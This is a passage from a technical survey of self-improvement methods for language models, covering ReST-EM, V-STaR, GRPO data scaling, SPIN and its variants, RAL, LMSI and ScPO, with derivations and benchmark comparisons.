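$$\log Z_\theta(x)=\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)}{q(y\mid x)}\right]\;\ge\;-\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

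The KL divergence on the right measures how far the model is from $q$. EM raises the bound in two alternating steps.

**E-step.** Hold the model fixed at $\theta_t$ and choose the best $q$, which is

$$q_{t+1}(y\mid x)=\frac{r(x,y)\,\pi_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}{Z_{\theta_t}(x)}.$$

This is the model's own distribution with the wrong solutions removed and the rest scaled up to sum to 1. Sampling from the model and discarding wrong solutions draws from this distribution. With this $q$, the bound equals $\log Z_{\theta_t}(x)$.

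**M-step.** Hold $q$ fixed and choose the model that brings the bound up as far as possible:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_{t+1}}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the kept solutions.

The E-step makes the bound exact and the M-step never lowers it, so the average of $\log Z$ over the training problems can't fall. This guarantee assumes unlimited samples and perfect fitting, and it doesn't extend to test problems.

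In practice, ReST-EM also weights problems differently than the equations do, where every problem counts equally because $q$ sums to 1 for each. It puts all the kept solutions into one training set, so a problem counts in proportion to how often the model solves it, up to a cap of 10 solutions. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) criticizes drawing a fixed number of samples per problem as a crude E-step. On a hard problem, nearly all of the model's probability is on wrong rationales, so those samples may contain no correct solution.

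Like STaR, ReST-EM fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model in every iteration. Singh and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning the latest model, as the earlier method ReST does. The two approaches did about equally well on the programming problems used for training, but restarting from the base model gave much better results on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark. Koh and colleagues found that continuing from the latest model worked better for STaR, but they tested each model only on the task it had trained on.

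### The PaLM 2 experiments

Singh and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 models on two datasets. MATH has 7,500 training problems from mathematics competitions, with gold answers. The introductory part of APPS has 2,342 programming problems, with test cases instead of gold answers. In each iteration, they sampled 32 solutions per MATH problem and 64 per APPS problem from the models, at temperature 0.7.

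On MATH, most of the improvement came in the first iteration. The large model, PaLM 2-L, reached 41.0% on the test set after the second iteration and 41.9% after the third. On APPS, nearly all of the gain came in the first iteration, and test accuracy fell in the second. Accuracy on the training problems rose linearly on both datasets. The team suspects overfitting, which would be worse on APPS because it has only a third as many problems as MATH. This pattern is consistent with the EM guarantee, which covers progress only on the training problems.

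On MATH, extra iterations helped slightly more than extra sampling. A single iteration with three times as many samples per problem reached 40.3%. Two ordinary iterations, with two-thirds as many samples in total, scored 0.7 points higher, and three scored 1.6 points higher. This is presumably because an improved model can solve problems that the original model almost never solves.

Singh and colleagues also varied the number of MATH questions in a single iteration. As few as 1,000 questions gave a large gain, but 4,000 did slightly worse than 2,000. They attributed the dip to random variation between runs, which they couldn't measure because repeating the experiment was too expensive. The result is good evidence that the method works with 1,000 questions, but only weak evidence about the effect of adding more.

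Training on the model's own solutions also worked better than training on human-written ones. Part of the reason is that ReST-EM can use up to ten solutions per problem, while the human set has one. To remove this advantage, the team took about 5,000 questions that the model had solved at least once, and trained on either one human solution or one randomly chosen model solution to each. The model solutions still gave better results. Singh and colleagues suggest that they are closer to what the model would naturally write. That can't be the only factor, because the smaller PaLM 2-S improved more when trained on PaLM 2-L's solutions than on its own. The larger model had solved more of the training questions, which probably outweighed the difference in style.

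ReST-EM helped the larger model slightly more, improving MATH accuracy by 6.3 points for PaLM 2-L and 5.9 for PaLM 2-S, whereas RFT had stopped helping at 33B. The most likely explanation is that there was less memorization, because MATH is harder than GSM8K and ReST-EM samples from a model that has never trained on the human solutions. ReST-EM also raised pass@k at every k tested, most at k = 1, and raised majority-vote accuracy with 64 samples from 44.0% to 48.8%. By this measure, the model's solutions were still varied after three iterations.

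### Why the findings on temperature and hints disagree with STaR

RFT and ReST-EM both succeeded at temperature 0.7. Zelikman and colleagues had tried 0.5 and 0.7 as a substitute for rationalization and consistently got worse models than with STaR's greedy solutions alone. They also found rationalization helpful, while Singh and colleagues left it out of ReST-EM after early trials because it produced many more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning. They reported no figures for those trials, and neither team tested the other's setup, so any explanation of these differences is partly guesswork.

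Starting accuracy probably explains much of the disagreement about temperature. Suppose 2% of a model's samples reach the right answer by luck. If another 3% reach it through sound reasoning, 40% of the samples the filter keeps are unsound. If 40% reach it through sound reasoning, only about 5% of the kept samples are unsound. GPT-J started at 3.1% on GSM8K, much closer to the first case. LLaMA 7B is about as large as GPT-J, and RFT improved it by nearly 6 points, so size was not the obstacle. But LLaMA 7B had already reached 35.9% by training on human solutions, and RFT also removed solutions with wrong calculations.

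The tasks differed too. Higher temperature did the clearest damage on STaR's arithmetic problems, where one random error can invalidate a scratchpad with a strict format. Rationalization helped much more on multiple-choice questions than on GSM8K, and Lee and colleagues' results on competition mathematics support the decision to leave rationalization out of ReST-EM.

Sampling many solutions also partly replaces rationalization. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that greedy decoding keeps only the solutions the model is most confident in, from which it learns little. Rationalization added harder problems to the training set by giving the model hints. With 32 random attempts at each problem, a reasonably good model solves many of these harder problems without a hint.

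### V-STaR: learning from the wrong solutions

RFT and ReST-EM still throw away every wrong solution. In V-STaR, Hosseini and colleagues used the wrong solutions to train a verifier, while the generator still trained only on correct ones. At test time, the generator samples 64 solutions to a problem, and the verifier picks the one it scores highest.

V-STaR was 6 to 17 points more accurate than earlier self-improvement and verification methods on mathematics, and 4 to 12 points more accurate on programming. The comparison with plain self-training favors V-STaR, because it uses 64 attempts at each test problem and the generator alone uses one. But the verifier also beat a majority vote over the same number of samples. Three iterations of 16 samples did better than one iteration of 48, in line with the ReST-EM result. A fourth iteration on a set of programming problems added only 0.3 points.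 Using the verifier to filter the generator's training data didn't help much.

### How much new problems add

More recent studies use much better models and mostly train with GRPO, rewarding solutions that match the gold answer. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They found that the error rate $L$ on held-out problems falls as a power of the amount of training data $D$:

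$$\log L=-k(N)\log D+E(N),\qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, and $K_{\max}$ and $N_0$ are fitted constants. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error rate by $2^{-k}$. Larger models have a larger $k$ and so learn more from the same data, but the benefit of size levels off beyond about 32 billion parameters. The formula also fitted Llama 3 models, which were less accurate than Qwen models of similar size.

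In a single pass over the data, adding problems also adds training. To separate the two, Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and repeated smaller sets of problems more often. Using each problem up to 25 times barely reduced accuracy, but using each one 100 times caused clear overfitting. Most of the improvement in their scaling curve may therefore come from longer training rather than new problems.

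In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on a single problem and compared the result with training on larger sets.

| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | Average of six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1 problem | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 2 problems | 74.8% | 36.6% |
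| 1,209 problems | 73.6% | 35.9% |

They chose the single problem after a training run on all 1,209 problems, but training on nearly any other problem they tried also raised the MATH-500 score by about 30 points or more. The exceptions were problems that the model rarely solved. Overfitting appeared only after about 1,400 steps, or more than a million samples. By then the model's reasoning on the training problem had become multilingual gibberish mixed with correct calculations, but its reasoning on test problems was still readable.

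A single gold answer can't teach a model much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of this ability. One of the problems that worked well is to calculate a wind speed, and its gold answer is 12.8 although the true value is about 12.7. The untrained model gave the more accurate answer in 58% of its attempts and 12.8 in only 6%. Some of the gain came from learning to present answers in the expected format, as did some of the gain from training on the full set. Wang and colleagues gained 27.4 points on MATH-500 even with no correctness reward, using only a term that encourages varied output.

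Whether so few problems are enough seems to depend on the model's pretraining. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained several models on sets of 8 to 2,048 problems. When Qwen models trained on mathematics or science, the number of problems made almost no difference to their accuracy in that subject. Llama models needed at least 512 problems to generalize well. The number of problems also affected Qwen's accuracy on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data.

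Trained with reinforcement learning on 8 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach its maximum training reward and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached its maximum in 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorizing answers, since its reasoning often didn't support them. Fine-tuning a Llama model on detailed reasoning before reinforcement learning let it generalize from little data, and further pretraining on mathematics strengthened the effect.

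They disagree with Wang and colleagues about what happens after the training reward levels off. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained at most 2.1 further points on the three benchmarks in their main comparison. In one of Wang and colleagues' single-problem runs, the average score rose another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, long after the model had mastered the problem. The cause of this difference is unclear, but it may be the different training sets and settings.

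The difficulty of the problems can matter as much as their number. In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on sets of 100, 200 and 500 computer-generated puzzles. Sets that mixed easy, medium and hard puzzles were up to five times as sample-efficient as sets of only easy ones.

Problems also become less useful as the model improves, because a problem gives GRPO no training signal when every sample is correct. In *Composition-RL* (2026), only about 3,000 of 12,000 problems were still useful in the later stages of training. The paper proposes combining existing problems into harder ones. The 12,000 problems form about 144 million ordered pairs, and using them requires no new gold answers, though a pair may not be as useful for training as a new problem.

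### Rejection sampling against reinforcement learning

Rejection sampling comes close to GRPO if it draws new solutions often enough. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. Its version of rejection sampling, RAFT, takes 1,024 problems at a time, samples four solutions to each from the current model, and trains on the correct ones. RAFT++ adds GRPO's clipping rule and a correction for solutions written by a slightly older version of the model. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

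| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed down, and GRPO overtook it. Training only on correct solutions had quickly made the model's output less varied, which left it less able to find new solutions. Wrong solutions seem to help GRPO by slowing this loss of variety. But they can also do harm: a simpler reinforcement learning method improved considerably when Xiong and colleagues removed the problems on which every sample was wrong. GRPO ignores such problems automatically.

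The gap is much wider when rejection sampling draws all its solutions at the start. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared RFT with GRPO on a counting task similar to the one Bauer and colleagues used, with at most 100 training problems. RFT drew 192 solutions per problem from the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base, with no human solutions added, while GRPO sampled from the current model for 300 steps. Given the same problems and total number of samples, GRPO was 8.4 points more accurate than RFT with easy problems and 9.2 points more accurate with mixed ones. RFT hardly improved on the untrained model, even though Chaudhry tried nine settings for each RFT training set and only one for GRPO.

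Chaudhry also tested whether GRPO's advantage comes from ignoring problems that the model always or never solves. Limiting both methods to the 73 problems that the model solved only some of the time didn't help RFT, and GRPO led by 10.9 points. Three rounds of RFT, each sampling from the latest model, recovered 3.2 of those points. That is only slightly more than the 2.3 points a score could change when the same model ran on a different machine.

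Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed problems came from hard test problems, where its accuracy rose from 29% to 58%, while RFT's accuracy stayed at or below 30%. Chaudhry didn't cap the number of solutions per problem in the RFT training set, so only 595 of the 7,961 solutions in the mixed set came from hard problems, which may partly explain the gap. ReST-EM's cap of 10 would have made the set more balanced, but Chaudhry didn't test this. The experiment covers one synthetic task and one model, so it shows a weakness of this version of RFT more than of rejection sampling in general.

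GRPO made the model more reliable but didn't let it solve more problems. With 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 98% of the first 100 test problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

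## SPIN: training against gold responses

STaR, RFT and ReST-EM only work if a program can check the final answer, which rules out most of what people ask chatbots to write. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng et al., 2024) introduced SPIN, which needs no checking. It requires a gold response to every prompt and treats that response as better than anything the model writes. The earlier methods train a model to imitate the best of its own output, but SPIN uses that output only as an example of what to avoid.

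### How SPIN works

SPIN starts from a model that has already been through ordinary fine-tuning on gold responses. Each iteration has three steps:

1. The current model, $\pi_t$, writes a reply $y'$ to each prompt $x$.
2. Training turns $\pi_t$ into a new model that favours the gold response $y$ over $y'$ more than $\pi_t$ did.
3. The new model takes the place of $\pi_t$ and writes the replies for the next iteration.

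One prompt, for example, is about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The gold response suggests buses but includes a caveat that it isn't based on current data. The starting model's response gave a figure of 55% for commuters who drive and figures for three other options, all probably made up. After one iteration, the model's response described the options without percentages.

The loss is

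$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\;\ell\big(\beta\,[\,s(y)-s(y')\,]\big),\qquad \ell(u)=\log(1+e^{-u}).$$

As in DPO, $s$ measures how much more likely training has made a text than it was under the reference model, which here is $\pi_t$. Since $\ell(u)=-\log\sigma(u)$, the SPIN loss is the DPO loss with the gold response as the better reply and the model's own reply as the worse one. But SPIN doesn't need anyone to compare the two replies, and it replaces the reference model in every iteration.

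Chen and colleagues describe SPIN as a game between two versions of one model. The older version writes replies, and the newer one gives every text a score $f$ that should be high for gold responses and low for replies. The older version must then shift towards high-scoring texts without changing too much. The best update multiplies its probability for each text by $e^{f/\beta}$ and rescales. Setting $f=\beta s$ makes the result identical to the newer version. The same training step therefore teaches the model to recognize gold responses and to write like them, so SPIN needs no separate classifier.

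### Why the dataset sets the ceiling

Chen and colleagues proved that, for small enough $\beta$, SPIN stops changing the model exactly when the model's replies have the same distribution as the gold responses.

Suppose the distributions already match. Then $y$ and $y'$ are interchangeable, so for any new model, a gap of $u$ between their scores is as likely as a gap of $-u$. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average of $\ell(u)$ and $\ell(-u)$ is at least $\ell(0)$. Leaving the model unchanged makes every gap zero and gives a loss of $\ell(0)$, so no change to the model can lower the loss.

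Now suppose they differ, and consider switching to a model that matches the gold distribution $p$ perfectly. At $\beta=0$ the loss is $\ell(0)$. As $\beta$ rises from zero, the loss changes at the rate

$$\ell'(0)\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_t)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,p)\big].$$

The bracket is positive and $\ell'(0)$ is negative, so the switch lowers the loss when $\beta$ is small enough.

The theorem assumes that the model is able to match the gold distribution and that training finds the exact minimum. It also only identifies the stopping point, without showing that the iterations get there. A second result describes the path. If training minimizes the loss exactly, the next model is

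$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1-1/\beta}\;p(y\mid x)^{\,1/\beta}.$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, A and B. The gold response is A 80% of the time, and the model initially generates A 20% of the time. With $\beta=2$, each iteration halves the remaining gap in log-odds, so the model's share of A rises from 20% to 50%, then 67%, 74% and 77%, approaching 80% without passing it. If A is the better reply, a model that always generated A would be better than the dataset, but SPIN would train it back down towards 80%.

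With $\beta$ below 0.5, exact updates would overshoot the target by more at each iteration. Chen and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ in all but the last iteration, so their method presumably worked because a low learning rate and short training kept the model far from the exact minimum.

The SPIN paper acknowledges that a fixed set of gold responses limits how good the model can get. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the mathematics of alignment, likewise describes SPIN as a way to recover a "demonstration-level policy". Ordinary fine-tuning has the same optimum, since its loss is also lowest when the model matches the gold distribution. SPIN can therefore bring a model closer to that limit with the same data, but it can't raise it.

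### Results on Zephyr-7B

The experiments started from a version of Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 dialogues. Chen and colleagues sampled 50,000 prompts from the same set, and the model wrote one reply to each. From the second iteration on, they also reused the previous iteration's replies, which doubled the training set to 100,000 pairs. The table gives the average over six benchmarks and three of the individual scores. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam. The paper numbers its iterations from 0, but here they start at 1.

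| Zephyr-7B | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.1 | 26.8 | 43.7 | 60.9 |
| One more pass of ordinary fine-tuning | 57.2 | 25.9 | 44.4 | 57.9 |
| DPO on 62,000 preference pairs | 61.3 | 33.4 | 55.2 | 58.5 |
| SPIN, iteration 1 | 60.8 | 35.1 | 49.2 | 60.0 |
| SPIN, iteration 2 | 62.1 | 35.8 | 55.2 | 59.3 |
| SPIN, iteration 3 | 63.0 | 38.1 | 54.9 | 59.9 |
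| SPIN, iteration 4 | 63.2 | 39.0 | 54.9 | 60.0 |

More than three-quarters of the total gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA. SPIN overtook DPO in the second iteration, even though the DPO run used preference labels from GPT-4. Running DPO after SPIN raised the average to 64.1, so the preference data still helped.

However, SPIN did benefit from a better model. The paper often refers to human data, but OpenAI's Turbo models wrote the UltraChat dialogues. SPIN imitated these dialogues but didn't need the Turbo models to judge anything.

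The gains shrank from 2.7 points in the first iteration to 0.2 in the fourth. Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth after the second iteration and raised $\beta$ to 5 for the fourth. Both changes limit how far the model can move, so the smaller gains don't necessarily mean that it had reached the ceiling.

New replies mattered more than extra training on old ones. When Chen and colleagues kept training on the first iteration's replies, most of the improvement came in the first two passes, and the model never matched the second iteration's model. In a single pass of the first iteration, the gain also grew as the training set went from 14,000 to 26,000 to 50,000 prompts. They didn't test larger sets, so it is unclear where the gain levels off.

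### Is SPIN better than ordinary fine-tuning?

Later experiments cast doubt on SPIN's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Zephyr model on all 200,000 dialogues. Its GSM8K score rose from 25.9% to 42.3%, whereas Chen and colleagues had seen a slight fall. SPIN, with 50,000 dialogues, reached at most 36.6%. It is unclear why the two papers disagree.

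Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, compared SPIN with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 50,000 gold responses. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and a Mistral-7B model on four benchmarks and averaged over five random seeds. After three iterations, SPIN's average was within 0.2 points of ordinary fine-tuning's on all three models. SPIN also has to generate new replies for every iteration, and on this evidence the extra computation is hard to justify.

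One reason may be that newer models' own replies are often as good as the gold responses. Li and colleagues point out that a gold response can be no better than the model's own reply, or worse, but SPIN still trains the model to prefer the gold response.

### Instability across iterations

SPIN can also get worse with more iterations. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this on Mistral-7B, and *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, by an overlapping team, found it on Zephyr-7B. Each paper proposed a successor to SPIN, called SPACE and T-SPIN respectively. All four runs, SPIN and the successor on each model, used 50,000 gold responses. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks, but the two papers used different sets, so only runs on the same model are comparable.

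| Iteration | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPIN | 48.4 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| Mistral-7B, SPACE | 48.4 | 50.2 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, SPIN | 38.6 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| Zephyr-7B, T-SPIN | 38.6 | 39.8 | 42.6 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 43.5 |

Both papers attribute the problem to SPIN's loss depending only on the gap between two scores. If the model's reply is identical to the gold response, the gap is zero whatever the new model does, so the loss is the same for every new model. But this argument holds only if the two texts match word for word. If only their distributions match, most pairs still differ, and the loss does penalize moving away from the previous model. A more likely problem is that the remaining differences between the texts are mostly random, so the model trains on noise.

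A better-documented consequence of using the gap is that the loss falls even if the gold response becomes less likely, as long as the model's own reply becomes less likely faster. This happened in the first iteration on Mistral-7B. On Zephyr-7B, for nearly half the samples, a higher score in training went with a lower probability of the model writing the text.

SPACE scores each text separately. With equal numbers of gold responses and replies, its loss is

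$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s(y))+\log\sigma(-s(y'))\big].$$

The first term rewards making gold responses more likely, and the second, making the model's replies less likely. If the two texts are identical, the terms balance at $s=0$, which keeps the model from changing. Sampling three or seven replies per gold response helped at first but made no real difference by the third iteration.

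T-SPIN drops the reference model and adds a second comparison, which trains the model to score its recent replies above those of the original model. The recent replies still differ from the original model's even when they are close to the gold responses. After two iterations on 50,000 gold responses, T-SPIN averaged 42.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 40.7% on the same number of responses and 42.0% on all 200,000.

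Li and colleagues trace the instability to scores that can grow without limit. Their version, SPIF, pulls the score of each gold response towards a fixed positive value and that of each model-generated reply towards a fixed negative one. It beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.8 points on their three models. SPACE, T-SPIN and SPIF all make better use of the gold responses, but they still train the model to match those responses, so their quality still limits how good the model can get.

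### Gold responses and gold answers

A model that trains on gold answers can find better reasoning than anyone has written down for it, because a gold answer specifies only the result, whereas a gold response specifies every word. ReST-EM benefited from this, since the model's own solutions were better training data than human ones, but SPIN would have trained the model against those solutions, including the correct ones.

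*FormulaSPIN* (2026) applies SPIN to writing spreadsheet formulas. In the first iteration, 71.4% of the model's formulas matched the gold formula exactly, but 83.9% gave the right result when run. About one formula in eight was therefore correct but different from the gold formula, and plain SPIN would treat it as a mistake.

Gold responses do have an advantage on hard problems, because they give the model a full solution even when it could not have found one itself. STaR, by contrast, learned nothing from the thousands of GSM8K problems it never solved.

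Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, combine some of the strengths of both. Their method, RAL, needs reference answers but no reference reasoning. The model reasons freely and then gives an answer. A second model, the judge, receives only the question and the answer, and estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference set. That probability is the model's reward under GRPO, and the judge keeps training on the model's latest answers. An earlier paper, *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), trains a critic to compare the model's answer with an expert's, but Bou and colleagues note that this method was less accurate than training with exact checking.

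They tested RAL on three tasks where exact checking was possible, to compare the two. The table shows RAL's results with the best judge for each task.

| Task | Fine-tuning on reference answers | RAL | GRPO with exact checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Reaching a target number with given numbers, in code | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Converting a molecule's text notation to its formula | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

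On multiplication, fine-tuning on the answers taught the model almost nothing, because it had to give the product without working it out. Fine-tuning did help on the chemistry task, perhaps because that task requires less explicit reasoning. RAL also depends on a capable judge. On the second task, the model reached only 71.8% with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, compared with 87.8% with a 32-billion-parameter one.

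RAL is most useful where no program can check the answer. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts for US medical research grants from the title alone. Experts who saw a real and a generated abstract side by side mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, which is about chance. Five AI judges made that mistake only 35% of the time. These results measure how closely the generated abstracts resemble real ones, not the quality of the science. The model had no research results, so any preliminary findings in its abstracts were invented.

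## ScPO: the same training with and without gold answers

SPIN needs gold responses and STaR needs gold answers, but label-free training needs neither. The STaR paper and the paper that introduced majority voting, by Wang and colleagues, both suggested training a model on its own majority answers, but neither team tried it. Wang and colleagues proposed it so that the fine-tuned model would need only one sample per question.

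### LMSI: fine-tuning on the majority answer

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, ran the experiment on PaLM-540B. Their method, LMSI, consists of a single round:

1. Sample 32 solutions to each training question at temperature 0.7, with a few worked examples in the prompt.
2. Find the majority answer and keep every solution that ends in it.
3. Write each kept solution in four formats, with and without examples in the prompt, and with and without the reasoning.
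4. Fine-tune the model on the result for 10,000 steps.

LMSI has no vote threshold, but questions with a clear majority add more solutions to the training set. If 30 of the 32 solutions agree, the question adds 30, and if only 8 agree, it adds 8. On the GSM8K training questions, answers with more votes were more likely to be correct, so wrong pseudo-labels tended to add fewer examples.

| PaLM-540B | One solution, before | One solution, after | Vote of 32, before | Vote of 32, after |
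|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5% | 73.5% | 74.4% | 82.1% |
| DROP (reading comprehension with numbers) | 70.6% | 76.2% | 78.2% | 83.0% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 86.4% | 93.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| ANLI-A3 (whether one text implies another) | 60.6% | 67.3% | 63.4% | 67.9% |

After training, a single solution was about as accurate on GSM8K as a majority vote had been before. Sharpening alone could explain that, but not the 7.7-point rise in voting accuracy, because sharpening doesn't change which answer wins a vote. The model's preferred answers must have improved too. Part of the rise may come from the voting temperature, which Huang and colleagues raised from 0.7 to 1.2 after comparing four settings. They think the best temperature was higher because training had made the model's output less varied.

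The reasoning mattered, as training on the answers alone brought accuracy with one solution to only 61.6%. A capable starting model mattered even more. LMSI raised accuracy from 5.4% to 6.1% on UL2, whose majority answers on GSM8K are nearly all wrong.

### How ScPO turns votes into preference pairs

LMSI discards the minority solutions. Self-Consistency Preference Optimization (ScPO), which Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, introduced, uses one of them as an example of what to avoid. For each problem, the current model samples $k$ solutions, usually 8. Let $V(y)$ be the number of samples that end in the same answer as solution $y$. ScPO takes a solution $y^+$ with the most common answer and a solution $y^-$ with the least common one, and keeps the pair if $V(y^+)$ reaches a threshold. In the first iteration on mathematics, the threshold was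 half the votes. Each pair has a weight:

$$w=\frac{V(y^+)-V(y^-)}{k}.$$

In problems A and B from the earlier example, the eight votes split five, two and one, so $w=(5-1)/8=0.5$ for both. On problem A, the pair teaches the model to prefer a correct solution to a wrong one. On problem B, the answers with five votes and one vote are both wrong, so the pair teaches the model to prefer one wrong solution to another. ScPO reinforces the majority's wrong answer but leaves out the two correct solutions, whereas GRPO with a majority-vote reward would train against them. If only one sample had been correct, though, ScPO could have used it as $y^-$ and trained against it. ScPO drops problem C because none of its answers has four votes.

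The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ScPO}}=-\,w\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y^+)-s(y^-)\,]\big)\;-\;\frac{\alpha\,w}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x).$$

The first term is the DPO loss multiplied by the weight, with the model from the start of the iteration as the reference. The second is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on $y^+$, averaged over its $|y^+|$ tokens. Prasad and colleagues set $\beta=0.5$ and $\alpha=1$. The DPO term can fall even while $y^+$ becomes less likely, as the gold responses did in SPIN. The second term counteracts this.

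The same loss works with gold answers, where $y^+$ is a correct solution, $y^-$ is an incorrect one, and every weight is 1. This existing method is called iterative reasoning preference optimization (IRPO). Comparing it with ScPO comes close to isolating the effect of the gold answers.

### The comparison on Llama-3 8B

Prasad and colleagues started from the base version of Llama-3 8B, because the instruction-tuned version may already have been trained on gold data from the benchmarks. The table gives accuracy with greedy decoding and with a vote over eight samples.

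| Llama-3 8B | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote | MATH, greedy | MATH, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.17% | 51.80% | 14.46% | 18.20% |
| Reward model, iteration 1 | 48.67% | 69.98% | 18.06% | 24.20% |
| Reward model, iteration 2 | 50.11% | 61.25% | 18.08% | 22.64% |
| LMSI, iteration 1 | 53.53% | 63.91% | 16.78% | 22.92% |
| LMSI, iteration 2 | 56.71% | 62.55% | 16.96% | 20.20% |
| ScPO, iteration 1 | 61.03% | 71.49% | 17.36% | 25.70% |
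| ScPO, iteration 2 | 63.91% | 71.11% | 19.72% | 24.58% |
| Gold answers, iteration 1 | 61.41% | 72.93% | 18.64% | 26.88% |
| Gold answers, iteration 2 | 64.29% | 72.56% | 20.32% | 26.88% |

With greedy decoding, ScPO was 0.4 points behind the run with gold answers on GSM8K and 0.6 points behind on MATH after two iterations. With voting, it was 1.5 and 2.3 points behind. When Prasad and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1 8B, ScPO with greedy decoding was 1.3 points behind on GSM8K and slightly ahead on MATH. But with voting, the gold run led by 4.5 points on GSM8K, so gold answers may have improved the model in a way that greedy accuracy doesn't measure.

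ScPO did benefit from some gold answers. Prasad and colleagues held out about 800 training questions from each benchmark and used accuracy on them to choose the vote threshold and the best checkpoint in each iteration. ScPO never trained on these answers, but someone with no labels at all would need another way to decide when to stop. Some of the 20-point gain on GSM8K in the first iteration probably came from learning the required answer format, since the starting model had no instruction tuning and saw no worked examples.

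After two iterations, ScPO was 7.2 points more accurate than LMSI on GSM8K. Without the weights it would still have been 5.9 points ahead, so most of the advantage came from training on pairs of chosen and rejected solutions. With greedy decoding, the weights added 1.3 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH, but they lowered voting accuracy on MATH by a point.

The reward-model baseline used the same kind of pairs but chose them with ArmoRM, a separate model that scores solutions. ArmoRM had trained on data from both benchmarks, yet it ranked a wrong solution above a correct one more often than the vote did. The vote produced more ties, but these don't affect training because their weight is zero.

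Prasad and colleagues also tested ScPO on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles about who lives in which house. The solutions aren't public, so they couldn't train a version on gold answers. Two iterations of ScPO raised the accuracy of Llama-3 8B Instruct from 11.6% to 18.1%, compared with 16.8% for LMSI and 17.2% for Llama-3 70B without further training. ScPO trained on the test puzzles and on reworded versions of them with much the same logic, so the comparison with the larger model isn't fair. Most of the gain was on easy puzzles, while accuracy on hard ones rose only from 0.4% to 2.5%.

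Voting suits these puzzles well because the answer is a whole table, and two wrong tables are unlikely to match exactly. Prasad and colleagues measured how well the vote count predicts correctness, with 1 being perfect, and found 0.92 on ZebraLogic, 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.68 on MATH.

### Why they stopped at two iterations

The second iteration of ScPO raised greedy accuracy on GSM8K by 2.9 points, but voting accuracy fell from 71.49% to 71.11%. On MATH, greedy accuracy rose by 2.4 points and voting accuracy fell by 1.1. The average vote share of the most common answer kept rising. This suggests that the second iteration mostly sharpened the model, making it give its majority answer more often without making that answer more likely to be correct.

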